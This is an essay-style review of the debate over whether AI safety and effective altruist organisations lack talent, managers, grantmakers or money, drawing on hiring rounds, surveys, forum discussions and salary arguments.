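Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, gave a discouraging report on strategy research in 2021. Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in this area, partly because too few people shared its concern for the very long-term future and had the right skills, and partly because nobody knew which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced people and found very little agreement, perhaps less than a few years before, even on whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer.

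This counts against Flynn's multiplier. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to clarify the strategy, but it was not obvious that they had made much progress. They may have lacked the aptitude Flynn described, or that aptitude may not be enough to answer the questions. Muehlhauser advised most people who wanted to try such research to work first in a relevant part of government or at a leading AI company, and ideally both. The reader with medical experience had argued something similar in 2017. One person who replied to Muehlhauser thought the work was more neglected than hard, because they had seen hardly any of the obvious first steps, such as a list of plausible goals.

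A list of that kind appeared soon afterwards. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) asked 229 people thought to know the subject about 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. The survey still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck, more than five years after Flynn did.

By then, the AI governance employers Sam Clarke interviewed for the 2023 study wanted people with a more practical skill, developing policies, partly because there were more chances to get useful policies adopted. Clarke thought such people were scarce because the work requires two abilities that rarely go together. A policy developer has to judge whether a measure would do more good than harm overall, which takes much the same abstract thinking as Flynn's research, and then work out what particular people in a ministry or company should do to carry it out.

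Some technical jobs also required disentangling. Clarke's example was asking how good decentralised AI training will get, meaning training a model on computers in many places. An employer cannot simply hand that question to an engineer, because part of the work is deciding exactly what to ask.

The interviewees' complaints about junior researchers would have surprised a reader of the 2017 essay. They said too few were comfortable leaving "Abstraction Land" to learn how a government makes decisions, how companies train AI systems, or how the United States has regulated cybersecurity. They also said that junior researchers spent too much effort finding out who in the field was working on what, which a new employee can pick up quickly. Clarke called these findings anecdotal and warned that interest in a kind of candidate did not mean there was a vacancy. One commenter noted that the findings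 also depend on the country, since someone highly qualified for policy work in Britain may be badly underqualified for it in the United States.

### Leaders and policy experts

The Meta Coordination Forum is a meeting of people who run effective altruist organisations. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, 25 attendees rated from 1 to 7 how much the movement would need each skill over the next five years. Leadership and strategy came top with an average of 6.8. Government and policy expertise also rated highly, and respondents agreed about it more than about most other skills. Philosophical training scored 3.0, although in 2017 philosophy had been the discipline closest to the field's scarcest skill.

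The comparison is rough, since most people with a philosophy degree are not comparable to Nick Bostrom, and the question covered the whole movement, not only AI. Respondents had 30 minutes for the survey, and some felt rushed. The organisers had also chosen attendees partly for their role in branding and funding decisions, which may have raised the scores for media skills. But an employer who discussed the results on the EA Forum found them familiar. This employer saw tens or even hundreds of people they would gladly hire as researchers, but found it much harder to find anyone who could develop a strategy and carry it out without supervision.

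Christopher Clay used the survey in August 2025 to argue that AI safety trains the wrong people. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Because research fellowships are the usual way in, many of the people now working in policy or running organisations first had to prove themselves as researchers, and may not be doing the work they are best at. Clay suggested that someone who just misses a research fellowship might be among the best 1% at government work.

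That last figure is a guess. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the subject, and the survey was the main published evidence, so Clay's view and the survey should not count as separate confirmations. The fellowship count also needs caution. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, written eight months later, found 15 to 20 programmes that prepare people for governance and policy, but that count was not limited to full-time programmes, and some of the people trained in them become researchers.

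An experienced recruiter who replied to Clay thought that a good deal of effort already went into training people for government and policy, but that nobody was doing the same for leadership and strategy, probably because nobody knew how. For a management job, the recruiter would choose a former researcher over a business-school graduate, because the researcher could learn to manage people adequately but the graduate could not learn enough about the technology to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed. If they are right, some of the research training that Clay thought misdirected is useful preparation for other jobs, though more for managing technical researchers than for persuading a congressional committee.

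### The skills in demand in 2026

The most recent evidence suggests a shortage of people with both technical and political knowledge. In interviews by MATS Research, the main gap in governance was people who understood policy and had direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what regulators can do, or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of this is hard to learn from books. Successful candidates could also work with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and tolerate frustrating procedures. MATS therefore recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, where they would learn more than by doing a policy project alone.

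*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports a need for people who combine the two kinds of knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Someone with both kinds of knowledge might know how to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities and how an agency writes a technical standard. The data behind the two needs are unpublished. At least a few governance fellowships left places empty despite plenty of applications, which suggests that many applicants lacked something basic.

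Employers can also create a shortage just by requiring a combination of traits. If one applicant in ten understands the technology, one in ten has worked in government and one in ten worries about catastrophic risk, and these traits are unrelated, only one in a thousand has all three. An employer could sometimes hire an engineer and a former congressional aide to work together instead. This doesn't work when one person has to answer a senator's technical question on the spot, but much policy work is less hurried.

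Political experience may also be worth less than employers suppose. A grantmaker quoted in the review argued that people who do advocacy learn little about which of their actions worked, because the results come late and are hard to trace. The grantmaker had entered the profession young and was explaining why funders hire young people, and so had a personal stake in the argument. Still, a lobbyist whose bill passes seldom knows whether it would have passed anyway.

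Experienced people are not always welcome in the field, either. One participant in the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety* reported hearing "too rigid and rule-bound" from several people when discussing a move into AI safety. The same participant complained that many jobs require start-up experience when people could have learned the same skills elsewhere. A career civil servant could be judged too rigid and lack start-up experience, yet have the knowledge of government that employers told MATS they could not find.

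## The view that organisations cannot absorb more people

Some people in the debate accept that the field has able applicants, open questions and money, but argue that it has too few experienced staff to put those applicants to work. A civil servant who moves into AI safety may know government well, but still needs someone to explain the field, suggest what to work on and check the first few memos. Flynn had already named limited institutional capacity as part of the problem in 2017.

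### Why a sixth researcher may add little

New employees take up other people's time before they produce anything useful. Somebody has to read applications, mark tests and hold interviews, then comment on the new employees' drafts and catch mistakes before a minister or donor sees them. In a young field few people can do this, and their employers usually need them for research or grantmaking too. An organisation with enough money and many good applicants may therefore be right to hire nobody this year.

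Suppose a think tank has one research manager, who can supervise five junior researchers. Each supervised junior writes four useful papers a year, so the think tank produces 20. An unsupervised junior writes only one, because most of their drafts answer the wrong question, so hiring a sixth junior raises output from 20 papers to 21. If the manager tries to help all six, the first five get less attention and output may not rise.

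Suppose the think tank finds a second manager. The sixth junior now writes four papers instead of one, and there is room for four more juniors who write four each, which brings the total to 40. The second manager has made 19 more papers possible, provided that the think tank can pay the extra juniors and suitable people apply. Until those four places are filled, each new junior again adds four papers.

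More money does little to speed this up if managers have to come from inside the field. If one of the five juniors is ready to manage after three years, the think tank will have two managers after three years and four after six, or growth of about 26% a year. It can grow faster by recruiting managers from elsewhere. If it saves its manager's time by no longer hiring juniors, it will train no new managers.

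### Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round

Open Philanthropy ran into this problem in 2018, when it advertised for generalist research analysts. It wanted some of them to evaluate its past grants and examine the assumptions behind its choice of causes. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes the hiring process, which included a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month paid trial.

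More than a hundred applicants to Open Philanthropy had very strong résumés and seemed to share its aims. It invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of the 12, plus one applicant whose work tests were so good that no trial was required. Muehlhauser did not give the total number of applicants or interviews. agent18 wrote that 59 people reached the interview, but the closest figure in Muehlhauser's account is 58, his count of the best performers on the work tests.

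Critics have since cited the hiring round as evidence that there is no shortage of talent. Muehlhauser did call the applicant pool strong, but he thought Open Philanthropy's ability to "assess and deploy" applicants, in the account's words, was weak.

Assessing candidates was slow. In most cases the hiring committee could not tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that it could reduce this to less than four to six weeks. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was somewhat informative, but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Tests borrowed from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years, seemed fairer but were less relevant to the job.

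Open Philanthropy found it difficult to put people to work because much of the work was new to it. It had no finished examples to show the trialists and few guides to what it expected, so they were often unsure how it would judge them. Muehlhauser thought completing the training materials could take years. Until then, Open Philanthropy could not take on even most of the strongest applicants, though several of those it turned down might do very well there later.

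The round also took a lot of staff time. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called it a full-year effort and said the organisation would not run such a large trial in 2019. Open Philanthropy had recommended well over $100 million in grants in 2018, and Karnofsky thought it might be several years before it tried to give away much more. It first wanted to build up its staff and think harder about which causes to support.

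Advertising more widely would probably not have helped. Of the 58 best performers, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in Open Philanthropy's networks, and none came from cold outreach. Personal encouragement seems to have mattered more, since Muehlhauser thought three of the five people hired might not have applied without it.

These were not AI policy jobs, and nearly every trialist spent part of the trial evaluating the farm animal welfare programme. A strong résumé also does not prove that someone could have done the work. But Muehlhauser listed better training materials, a clearer definition of the work and better assessment of applicants among the best ways to increase the organisation's long-run capacity to hire such analysts. Better training materials would not have been the solution if the pool had simply been too weak.

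Peter Hurford, who ran the research organisation Rethink Priorities, described a similar limit at about the same time. In comments quoted in agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, Hurford felt held back much more by money, management capacity and the danger of growing too fast for the team's culture than by a lack of talented applicants. Rethink Priorities was short of money as well as managers, so a donation would have helped it more than it would have helped Open Philanthropy.

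### What employers told MATS

MATS Research heard much the same in its interviews in late 2025. John Teichman conducted all 23, with people at funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits and government bodies that MATS picked from its own knowledge of the field. The report gives Teichman's impressions, without a count of how many interviewees made each point.

The main complaint was that too few senior people could supervise others. Even with money to hire, each senior researcher could guide only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work suffered. Employers therefore looked for people who needed almost no supervision, a practice MATS calls "hyper-selectivity". They also relied heavily on references from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would use up the time they were trying to save. Having worked with a candidate counted for more than an interview or even a publication.

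Some interviewees found a three-month fellowship too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Open Philanthropy had needed about two months to judge its trialists. Other interviewees preferred four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. A few larger organisations had room for more staff but could not get the posts approved internally.

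MATS trains junior researchers and was asking for donations when it published the report, so it had some reason to say that the field needs better training. Its finding that employers struggle to take on juniors is more believable, because MATS had no obvious reason to say so.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical fellowships in 2026. If 2,000 of them took supervised jobs in the field, and each manager could manage five people, they would need 400 managers. The real need is smaller, because some fellows do more than one programme, leave the field or work independently. But the review describes research managers as particularly hard to find. It adds that a good one need not be a great researcher.

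Managers of other kinds are scarce too. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to grow, so filling that post can allow it to hire several researchers. According to the review, employers want someone experienced who also cares about the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment. This finding rests partly on five unpublished interviews. Outsiders can also miss a shortage of leaders, because a researcher may take over an organisation out of duty when nobody suitable applies.

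### AI tools and junior staff

MATS Research found that AI was making employers more selective, although it might have been expected to ease the shortage by doing routine work. Software teams increasingly let AI agents build whole features on their own. Senior engineers could see when the resulting code was badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accepted bad code that their colleagues then had to rewrite.

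The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years. They thought they would have more use for people who could choose good research questions, work well with others and direct AI systems. In the imaginary think tank, AI tools might write most first drafts. A junior who could not tell a good draft from a bad one would then add even less than one paper, and the manager would have more to check.

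This is a forecast by employers, and it could be wrong. A reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, and was told that MATS had not formally assessed it, though its broad categories still seemed sound. AI could also take over some of the supervision, for instance by reviewing a junior's code before a senior colleague sees it. If it did this well, one manager might be able to supervise more than five people.

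### Evidence from policy organisations

Most of the MATS interviews were about technical research, and evidence on policy organisations is thin. But some findings in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* fit the absorption view poorly. The governance fellowships that left places empty had the capacity to take more people, so a lack of supervisors does not explain why they left those places empty.

The view also applies less to government. A ministry or congressional office already has managers, who can teach a newcomer how a bill moves through committee even if they know little about AI. The office's growth depends more on how many posts the legislature will fund. A fellow placed there gets an experienced supervisor whom the field did not have to train. 80,000 Hours could therefore be right that governments have room for hundreds more people, even if AI policy think tanks can take very few.

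The clearest evidence of a limit on how many people policy work can absorb comes from its funders. Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that his AI governance team has hired several people straight from university or soon after, but can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. He was replying to a reader who wondered why there were so few such hires.

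### The shortage of grantmakers

Grantmakers investigate proposals, recommend which ones a donor should fund, and look for people to start projects that nobody has proposed. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety, a rough figure that Hazell said took about 20 minutes to produce. Hazell, who had recently left the AI governance team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expected these grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion a year before long, or about $17 million to $33 million each.

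In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year with money from its main donor alone. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient often hired fewer people than it had planned to, and the money the missing hires would have granted was usually held for another year. It had just extended an application deadline because too few people had applied.

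The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to understand. Alexander could name five organisations that could use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, gives temporary grantmakers a month or two to investigate such groups and then lets them direct millions of dollars. Alexander, who was sometimes one of these grantmakers, asked why Coefficient could not do the same.

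Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or because Coefficient has not had time to look at the organisation again. More importantly, his team planned to spend much of its new staff time working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders to supply it, which takes far longer than judging applications.

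Another reader doubted the shortage, estimating that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 were grantmakers, a ratio of 28 to one. If organisations have perhaps ten staff on average, each grantmaker would have only about three organisations to look after. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if someone funded them. That is a fair answer if grantmakers bring in new people and found new organisations, but 50 may be enough if they mostly renew existing grants.

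One commenter asked why Coefficient was hiring rather than investigating its grants less thoroughly. Another replied that funders in the field already seemed to demand less than they had a year earlier.

Two funders have grown quickly. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the grantmaking team at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four people to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled. Even faster growth might lower the quality of their work, though this is the review's guess and neither foundation had said so. Both teams grew far faster than the 26% a year in the think tank example, so a shortage of managers did not keep either one small for long.

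### What new money would do

Donors may soon have much more to give. The AI company Anthropic is planning to list its shares, which would make it easier for its founders and staff to sell theirs and donate the proceeds. In spring 2026 a prediction market gave an 84% chance of a listing by the end of March 2027, and by November the company had filed amended papers for it.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which might support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. Chuzeville tried to estimate how much of it would reach AI safety after donors had sold their shares, decided how fast to give and chosen between causes. The number of grantmakers the field needs depends heavily on that amount. If AI safety received 1% of $37 billion, it would get $370 million a year, enough to occupy about 12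 grantmakers who each direct $30 million. At 10%, it would get $3.7 billion and need more than 120 grantmakers, at least twice as many as Hazell thought existed. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says the field will need dozens more grantmakers.

A small team may be able to handle more than $30 million per person. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, and the total shown on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. The increase does not show whether the additional grants were as good as the earlier ones.

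If donations grow faster than the number of people who can spend them well, each extra dollar will do less good and each extra grantmaker, founder or research manager will do more. The imaginary think tank, for example, gains almost nothing from a larger budget until it has a second manager. In that case, earning to give would become less attractive for people who could do one of these jobs.

But donors can also use the money to get experienced managers, either by paying enough to attract them from government or industry or by supporting universities and other institutions that already have them. Some organisations are also still short of money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that well over half of all donations to AI safety come from Coefficient, which does not fund some entire categories of projects. A new donor would help those projects more than another grantmaker at Coefficient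 would.

### Whether a lack of managers is a lack of talent

One objection is that an organisation without enough managers is still talent-constrained, because managers are people with rare skills. agent18 listed this among at least five meanings of the term in use. The objection succeeds under the test 80,000 Hours proposed in 2015. A second manager would do far more for the think tank than a donation equal to the manager's salary, so the think tank is short of managerial talent.

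By the same test, the field has no shortage of junior researchers, and most people who hear that a field lacks talent are closer to juniors than managers. A commenter named Joel, whom agent18 quoted, pointed out that nobody would call an organisation funding-constrained if it could not use more money. Joel found it just as odd to call an organisation talent-constrained if it could not use the talent already available, and preferred the term "organizational capacity bottleneck".

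Whether an organisation describes its shortage as one of talent or of supervision affects whom it hires. An organisation that thinks it lacks talent will advertise for more researchers, and its few senior staff will spend months choosing among the applicants. If it knows that it lacks supervision, it can look for an experienced manager from another field, promote a competent researcher who is good with people, or write the guides that Open Philanthropy's trialists lacked. A recent graduate might do better to start in a government department or a large company, where there are people to learn from, and apply to a think tank later.

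Each organisation saves time by hiring only people trained elsewhere, but if all of them follow this advice this strictly, nobody trains the next group of managers. Donor-funded fellowships fill part of the gap, but they last only a few months, and learning to run a team usually takes years.

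## The view that there is no general shortage

An employer may turn down good candidates because it has too few managers or because it already has all the staff it needs. Sceptics think the second explanation deserves more credit than it gets. If good candidates already outnumber the jobs, urging more people to apply mostly produces more rejections. The sceptics started from the experience of applicants, but their best argument is that an employer with money and a serious shortage ought to be raising its salaries.

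### Twenty applications

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* is a pseudonymous account by an applicant who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The applicant reached what seemed to be the final stage for five posts, including a project manager job with GovAI, which was then part of FHI. One application took 50 hours. After hearing for years that the movement badly needed people, the applicant felt that this had really meant other, more capable people.

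The applicant's list is a little less bleak than the headline. Of the 20 applications, the applicant withdrew from three, one of them over a visa. Two more were unsolicited approaches, one to an organisation that never replied and the other to one that decided not to hire anyone. The applicant competed for the other 15 jobs and was rejected. The applicant also warned that the experience might not apply to jobs in global health or animal welfare, and that people who had worked outside research and hospitals might do better.

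But the applicant knew several others with similar records who had each applied unsuccessfully for at least five posts. One person who replied had won a place on an FHI research programme that had rejected the applicant, but had been turned down by Open Philanthropy. These cases show that employers were not short of committed people with excellent grades, though they are too few to show how many good people the movement turned away.

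Later figures from one employer also support this view. *Is it still hard to get a job in EA?* (2022) covers 12 vacancies at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and main forum, from January 2021 to April 2022, when the centre was growing fast. On average, about 54 people applied for each of its main posts and one received an offer, a rate of 1.9%. A commenter added that everyone who received an offer had accepted it, which suggests that the pay was high enough to get the people the centre wanted.

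### agent18's test

In March 2020, agent18 tried to replace such stories with a test: an organisation is short of a type of talent if it is actively hiring for that skill and cannot find people who have it. agent18 applied the test to organisations and ignored claims about whole causes, because such claims were of little use to someone planning a career. For example, even if AI strategy needs disentanglement research, a reader still does not know whether FHI would hire anyone who learned to do it.

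Surveys from 2017 to 2019 had found that leaders of effective altruist organisations felt more constrained by talent than by money. agent18 compared these answers with what happened when organisations advertised jobs. Open Philanthropy had filled its analyst posts from the large pool described earlier. In November 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation wanted one researcher and one operations person. It received 66 applications in two weeks, interviewed ten people, gave four a trial and hired two. Managers at Rethink Priorities and The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to charities that fight global poverty, reported no trouble finding good candidates.

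In AI strategy and policy, agent18 found no sign of a shortage except in disentanglement research. This was the weakest part of the essay, because agent18 had no AI policy hiring round to examine and relied on what Flynn had written two and a half years earlier. Flynn had said that most of the work had to wait. That would explain why few employers were hiring, but it does not show that they had plenty of suitable applicants.

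In a rewritten version, agent18 withdrew the evidence on disentanglement research. In the essay, Flynn gave opinions about what the field lacked, but did not say whether FHI had vacancies or would hire everyone who met its standard. Without Flynn's essay, agent18 lost the one exception and most of the evidence for the general conclusion about AI policy.

In the rewrite, agent18 also withdrew a concession that the US government needed AI policy staff. agent18 had made it after reading that the Joint AI Center supposedly wanted 200 recruits. After three hours of checking, agent18 estimated from LinkedIn that the centre had hired about 40 people in two years, perhaps ten of whom worked on policy, or five a year. The 80,000 Hours job board had listed about ten AI policy posts in three months, including internships, which comes to 40 a year. Both counts are probably too low, since LinkedIn is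 a poor guide to the staff of a defence agency and a job board lists only what its editors choose. Still, 40 a year is far below "hundreds", and agent18 was right to ask for a count.

One organisation, Charity Entrepreneurship, did fail the test. It trains people to found charities, and in 2019 it filled only 17 of about 20 places. It told agent18 that it would have taken more people if there had been better candidates. The following year it had more than ten times as many applications, so agent18 expected this shortage to disappear.

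A reader identified only as STM noticed that agent18's essay used survey answers and rejection rates as evidence for the same claim, which was part of the reason agent18 admitted that the meaning of "talent-constrained" had drifted. An employer can reject 97% of applicants and still truthfully tell a survey that it lacks talent. agent18 therefore began the new version with the narrower question of whether organisations can hire enough people with a particular skill at a particular salary, but then had to leave out the salary because agent18 had no examples that included it.

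### A shortage at what salary?

STM's main point was about salary. Nobody says that there are no onions, STM wrote, only that there are none at 10 rupees a kilogram, and when the price rises, traders import them. Many researchers with good publications earn well under $100,000 in other fields. Some of them would surely move for double the pay, or could learn a neighbouring subject in a few years. An employer desperate for such people would raise its offer, and STM suggested that one that could not afford to was just short of money.

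Naik (2014) had asked nearly the same question six years earlier in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*. Some of the biomedical professors discussed above would have given up millions of pounds in funding for one outstanding researcher. Naik wondered why such employers did not offer that researcher a good part of the money.

Naik considered several explanations. The employer may not have the money. A professor, for example, can prefer a brilliant colleague to a £1 million grant without having £1 million to spend. Outstanding people may see the advertised salary and never apply. Some employers think that a person who asks for high pay cannot care much about the mission. Others worry that existing staff would be resentful, or that donors would be put off by a charity that paid its chief executive $300,000. In most of these cases, the employer could hire the person it needs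 if it had more money or more freedom in spending it.

Non-profits find it particularly hard to raise salaries to fill posts. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (2019) quotes a comparison between people who earned $400,000 a year at age 38 and heads of hunger charities, who averaged $84,000. It also cites an analysis of more than 27,000 American non-profits that found chief executives' pay mostly follows what organisations of the same size pay. Salaries set by custom do not rise when suitable people become scarce, so a post can stay empty for a long time even though someone would have taken it for higher pay. Inflexible pay also seems to explain much of the federal government's difficulty in hiring AI specialists.

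80,000 Hours had already accepted part of this argument in 2015, when it wrote that money can always be turned into talent at some rate, but that in some causes this is slow and expensive. Suppose an organisation pays ten researchers $100,000 each and doubles everyone's salary to attract more. If five suitable people come, the wage bill rises from $1 million to $3 million, and each newcomer has cost $400,000. If only one comes, that person has cost $1.2 million. In the second case, an adviser who finds one more suitable researcher willing to work for the old salary saves the organisation $1.1 million a year. It is reasonable to call that a shortage of talent, even though money could in principle solve it.

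Supply also takes time to respond to price. Higher onion prices can bring in imports within weeks, but farmers need a season to grow more, and nobody can produce another person with ten years' experience in Congress in less than ten years. If a think tank hires one by outbidding a Senate office that was also working on AI, it ends its own shortage but the field gains little. Naik allowed for this delay, accepting that talk of a talent shortage can make sense for society as a whole if more people ought to train for certain work when they are young. That is close to what 80,000 Hours tells students, but it is a much weaker reason to tell people who are already qualified that employers are desperate for them.

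### What higher pay may not buy

A second reply is that employers want qualities that higher pay does not give people and that are hard to spot in applicants. GiveWell's *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013) is the classic statement of this view. GiveWell had enough money to hire and was trying to, but still had too few staff for its plans.

GiveWell's research analysts had to decide which questions to pursue and which facts mattered, and GiveWell could rely on their work only if its senior staff would have made similar choices. Résumés and interviews of an hour or two hardly predicted which candidates would choose this way. Some people who looked exceptional turned out to be a poor fit, and some of the best hires had looked borderline. GiveWell believed, with moderate confidence, that people who cared strongly about its mission did better work because they tended to ask the questions its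 own staff would ask. It had much less trouble buying bookkeeping and simple web development, because it could define the task in advance and judge candidates by similar work they had done elsewhere.

Doubling the salary would not make good judgement easier to recognise, and might make it harder. One commenter suggested that very good pay could attract people who mainly want a well-paid job.

This is a good answer to the idea that money can be turned into staff quickly, but only a partial answer to STM. GiveWell also reported that it had consistently hired people for far less than they could earn in business, and it did not describe any attempt to find out what much higher salaries would do. The argument also applies to some jobs more than others. An employer can learn a lot from a résumé about whether someone can follow bills through Congress or run payroll, but much less about whether they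 would choose the right policy to support. A group hiring someone to make that choice may have money and hundreds of applicants but still not find anyone it trusts.

### The reply from 80,000 Hours

An 80,000 Hours staff member, whom agent18's rewritten essay calls only "Banjo", replied to the original essay in the comments. Banjo apologised for the distress the advice had caused, then made two main objections to the analysis.

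The first was that the number of applicants is weak evidence of whether an organisation lacks talent. The people it hired may have been much better than the rest, or it may have wanted to hire more than it did. agent18 answered that the essay had also counted the people who passed several rounds of tests, which is better evidence of quality than the number of applications. agent18 also asked for one real case in which the successful candidate was far better than the others, but the person who replied had already said that work on COVID-19 left no time for further questions.

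The second objection was that agent18 had mixed different kinds of organisation. Groups focused on the long-term future, including those working on AI, were the most short of people. Charities in global health and farm animal welfare needed money more than people, and GiveWell's top charities alone could have used about $100 million, so it was unsurprising that The Life You Can Save and Charity Entrepreneurship could find staff. The criticism is fair, because agent18's sample depended on which employers had written about their hiring. But it leaves very little evidence on either side about long-term organisations. agent18's only example was Open Philanthropy, which had not lacked good applicants, and the reply contained no example of an organisation that had searched for a researcher and failed to find one.

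Eight months later, in the 80,000 Hours interview with Koehler, Todd repeated the organisation's 2018 advice to say which kinds of people are scarce instead of speaking of talent in general. A sceptic who denies only a general shortage can agree with that advice.

### The complaint of July 2025

In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Siobhan Ball reported that most of the roles she had applied for drew 300 to 400 applicants, and that one at Open Philanthropy drew more than 1,200. She had tried small and new organisations as well as famous ones. Ball argued that most of these jobs, in areas such as communications and fundraising, did not need an exceptional person, so employers could hire someone decent from a directory of candidates and save the cost of a long search. She also knew a woman who had spent eight years at a leading organisation in the movement and was now competing with newcomers.

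Others had similar stories. One commenter with three doctorates, who had co-founded the movement's Belgian branch, had applied unsuccessfully for almost 50 jobs at 30 organisations in two years and expected to become a schoolteacher.

Several people answered that application counts exaggerate the competition. One was sure that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications had been careless or automated and had no chance, which would still leave up to 400 serious ones. Bella, who works at 80,000 Hours, argued that members of the movement could not be applying in their hundreds for every post, because the 80,000 Hours job board then listed 715 jobs and the movement had perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 members. Ball replied that she had counted all applicants, not just members of the movement, and asked whether any of the listed jobs received very few applications. Bella did not have that information. Five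 hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours itself had each drawn between 91 and 137 people.

The best evidence for a continuing shortage came from a commenter named Lauren, whose organisation advertises jobs in animal advocacy. Of about 3,000 jobs it published from 2021 to 2024, it classed about 380 as high-impact. Employers had to advertise 18% of those again, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A repeated advertisement is better evidence than an opinion survey because it usually means the first search failed.

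The comparison is flawed because Lauren's organisation counted a job as high-impact partly if it needed skills already thought to be scarce. The figures also imply that employers filled about four in five of these jobs without readvertising them. They concern animals, not AI. Lauren agreed with Ball that there were too few high-impact jobs for all the talented people who wanted them, and said her organisation had begun to recommend donating and policy work as well. Similar figures for AI policy would do more to settle this argument than another count of applicants.

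### The complaint of February 2026

Nick could not see why employers with money and excellent applicants did not create more jobs, if the next five or ten years were as important as they said. Barnes replied that impressive applicants often lack the particular skills and knowledge of the field that a job requires. Nick thought this only confirmed that there was a surplus of good applicants, because an employer with 300 of them will choose the one who needs the least training and can describe the other 299 as a poor fit. He contrasted this with technology companies during the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thought showed real urgency by expanding quickly and training people who did not quite match the job.

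The comparison shows well how employers behave when they want more staff at almost any price. It is less good as a model to follow, since many of those companies announced large layoffs in 2022 and 2023. A small policy group that hired as freely could also do harm by giving a minister bad advice. Even so, employers who believe that time is short should be more willing than most to train people, and Nick's question about why they do not spend more on training and middle managers is hard for them to answer.

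Nick also objected to high salaries for senior staff. He had seen a figure of $600,000 for Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, and asked why it did not pay him a little less and hire more researchers. STM, by contrast, had demanded that employers prove a shortage by raising pay. If organisations offer very high salaries to a few senior people and modest ones to everybody else, STM's argument implies that they are short of senior people but have enough junior ones. One reported salary is thin evidence of such a pattern.

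Alex Parry, another commenter, doubted that even senior people were as rare as employers believed. Parry had concluded from conversations with mid-career people that organisations value a couple of years in an effective altruist job more than much longer experience with more responsibility elsewhere.

The discussion then turned to what applicants should be told. Ebenezer Dukakis compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advertisements are accurate about the tacos, but people who drive across town and get none will not come back. Dukakis wanted the restaurant to keep advertising but mention that it only had tacos for the first 50 customers.

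Ula Zarosa, who has worked for several of the movement's charities, doubted that anyone could give such a warning without putting off the rare people whom employers need. Bella had similarly said the year before that people who underrate themselves would be the first to stay away. That is a real harm, but vague encouragement also harms people with little time to spare. One commenter, who was trying to change careers while caring for small children, asked whether graduates of elite colleges were already filling the jobs, because if so there was no point in applying. An employer could help by publishing how many people applied for its last few jobs, how many reached the final round and whether it filled the jobs.

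## How replaceability changes the estimated value of one hire

How much good an applicant would do by taking a job depends on what would happen to the post, the runner-up and the applicant if the applicant didn't take it. Knowing how many people reached the final round and whether the employer filled the job is not enough to work this out. Depending on the method of counting, the estimated value of the same hire can be everything the job produces, a small part of it, or a loss.

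The simplest way to estimate the value of a hire is to credit that person with all the job's results. If an analyst's memo persuades a ministry to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, the analyst gets credit for the testing. This overstates the value of taking the job whenever someone else would have written much the same memo.

Todd's (2012) thesis on career choice, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, described a correction called the Simple Analysis, which subtracts what a replacement would have achieved. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the analyst's work is worth 100 units of good and the runner-up's would have been worth 80. On the Simple Analysis, the analyst adds 20.

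### MacAskill's argument for earning to give

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill used this subtraction to defend earning to give. In the main example of *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), a graduate named Sophie can work as a doctor for a charity in a developing country on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate two-thirds of it. If she would save ten lives a week as a doctor and the next candidate would save nine, her taking the charity job saves only one extra life a week. But whoever would otherwise take the well-paid job would probably donate very little, so nearly all of her donations would be additional.

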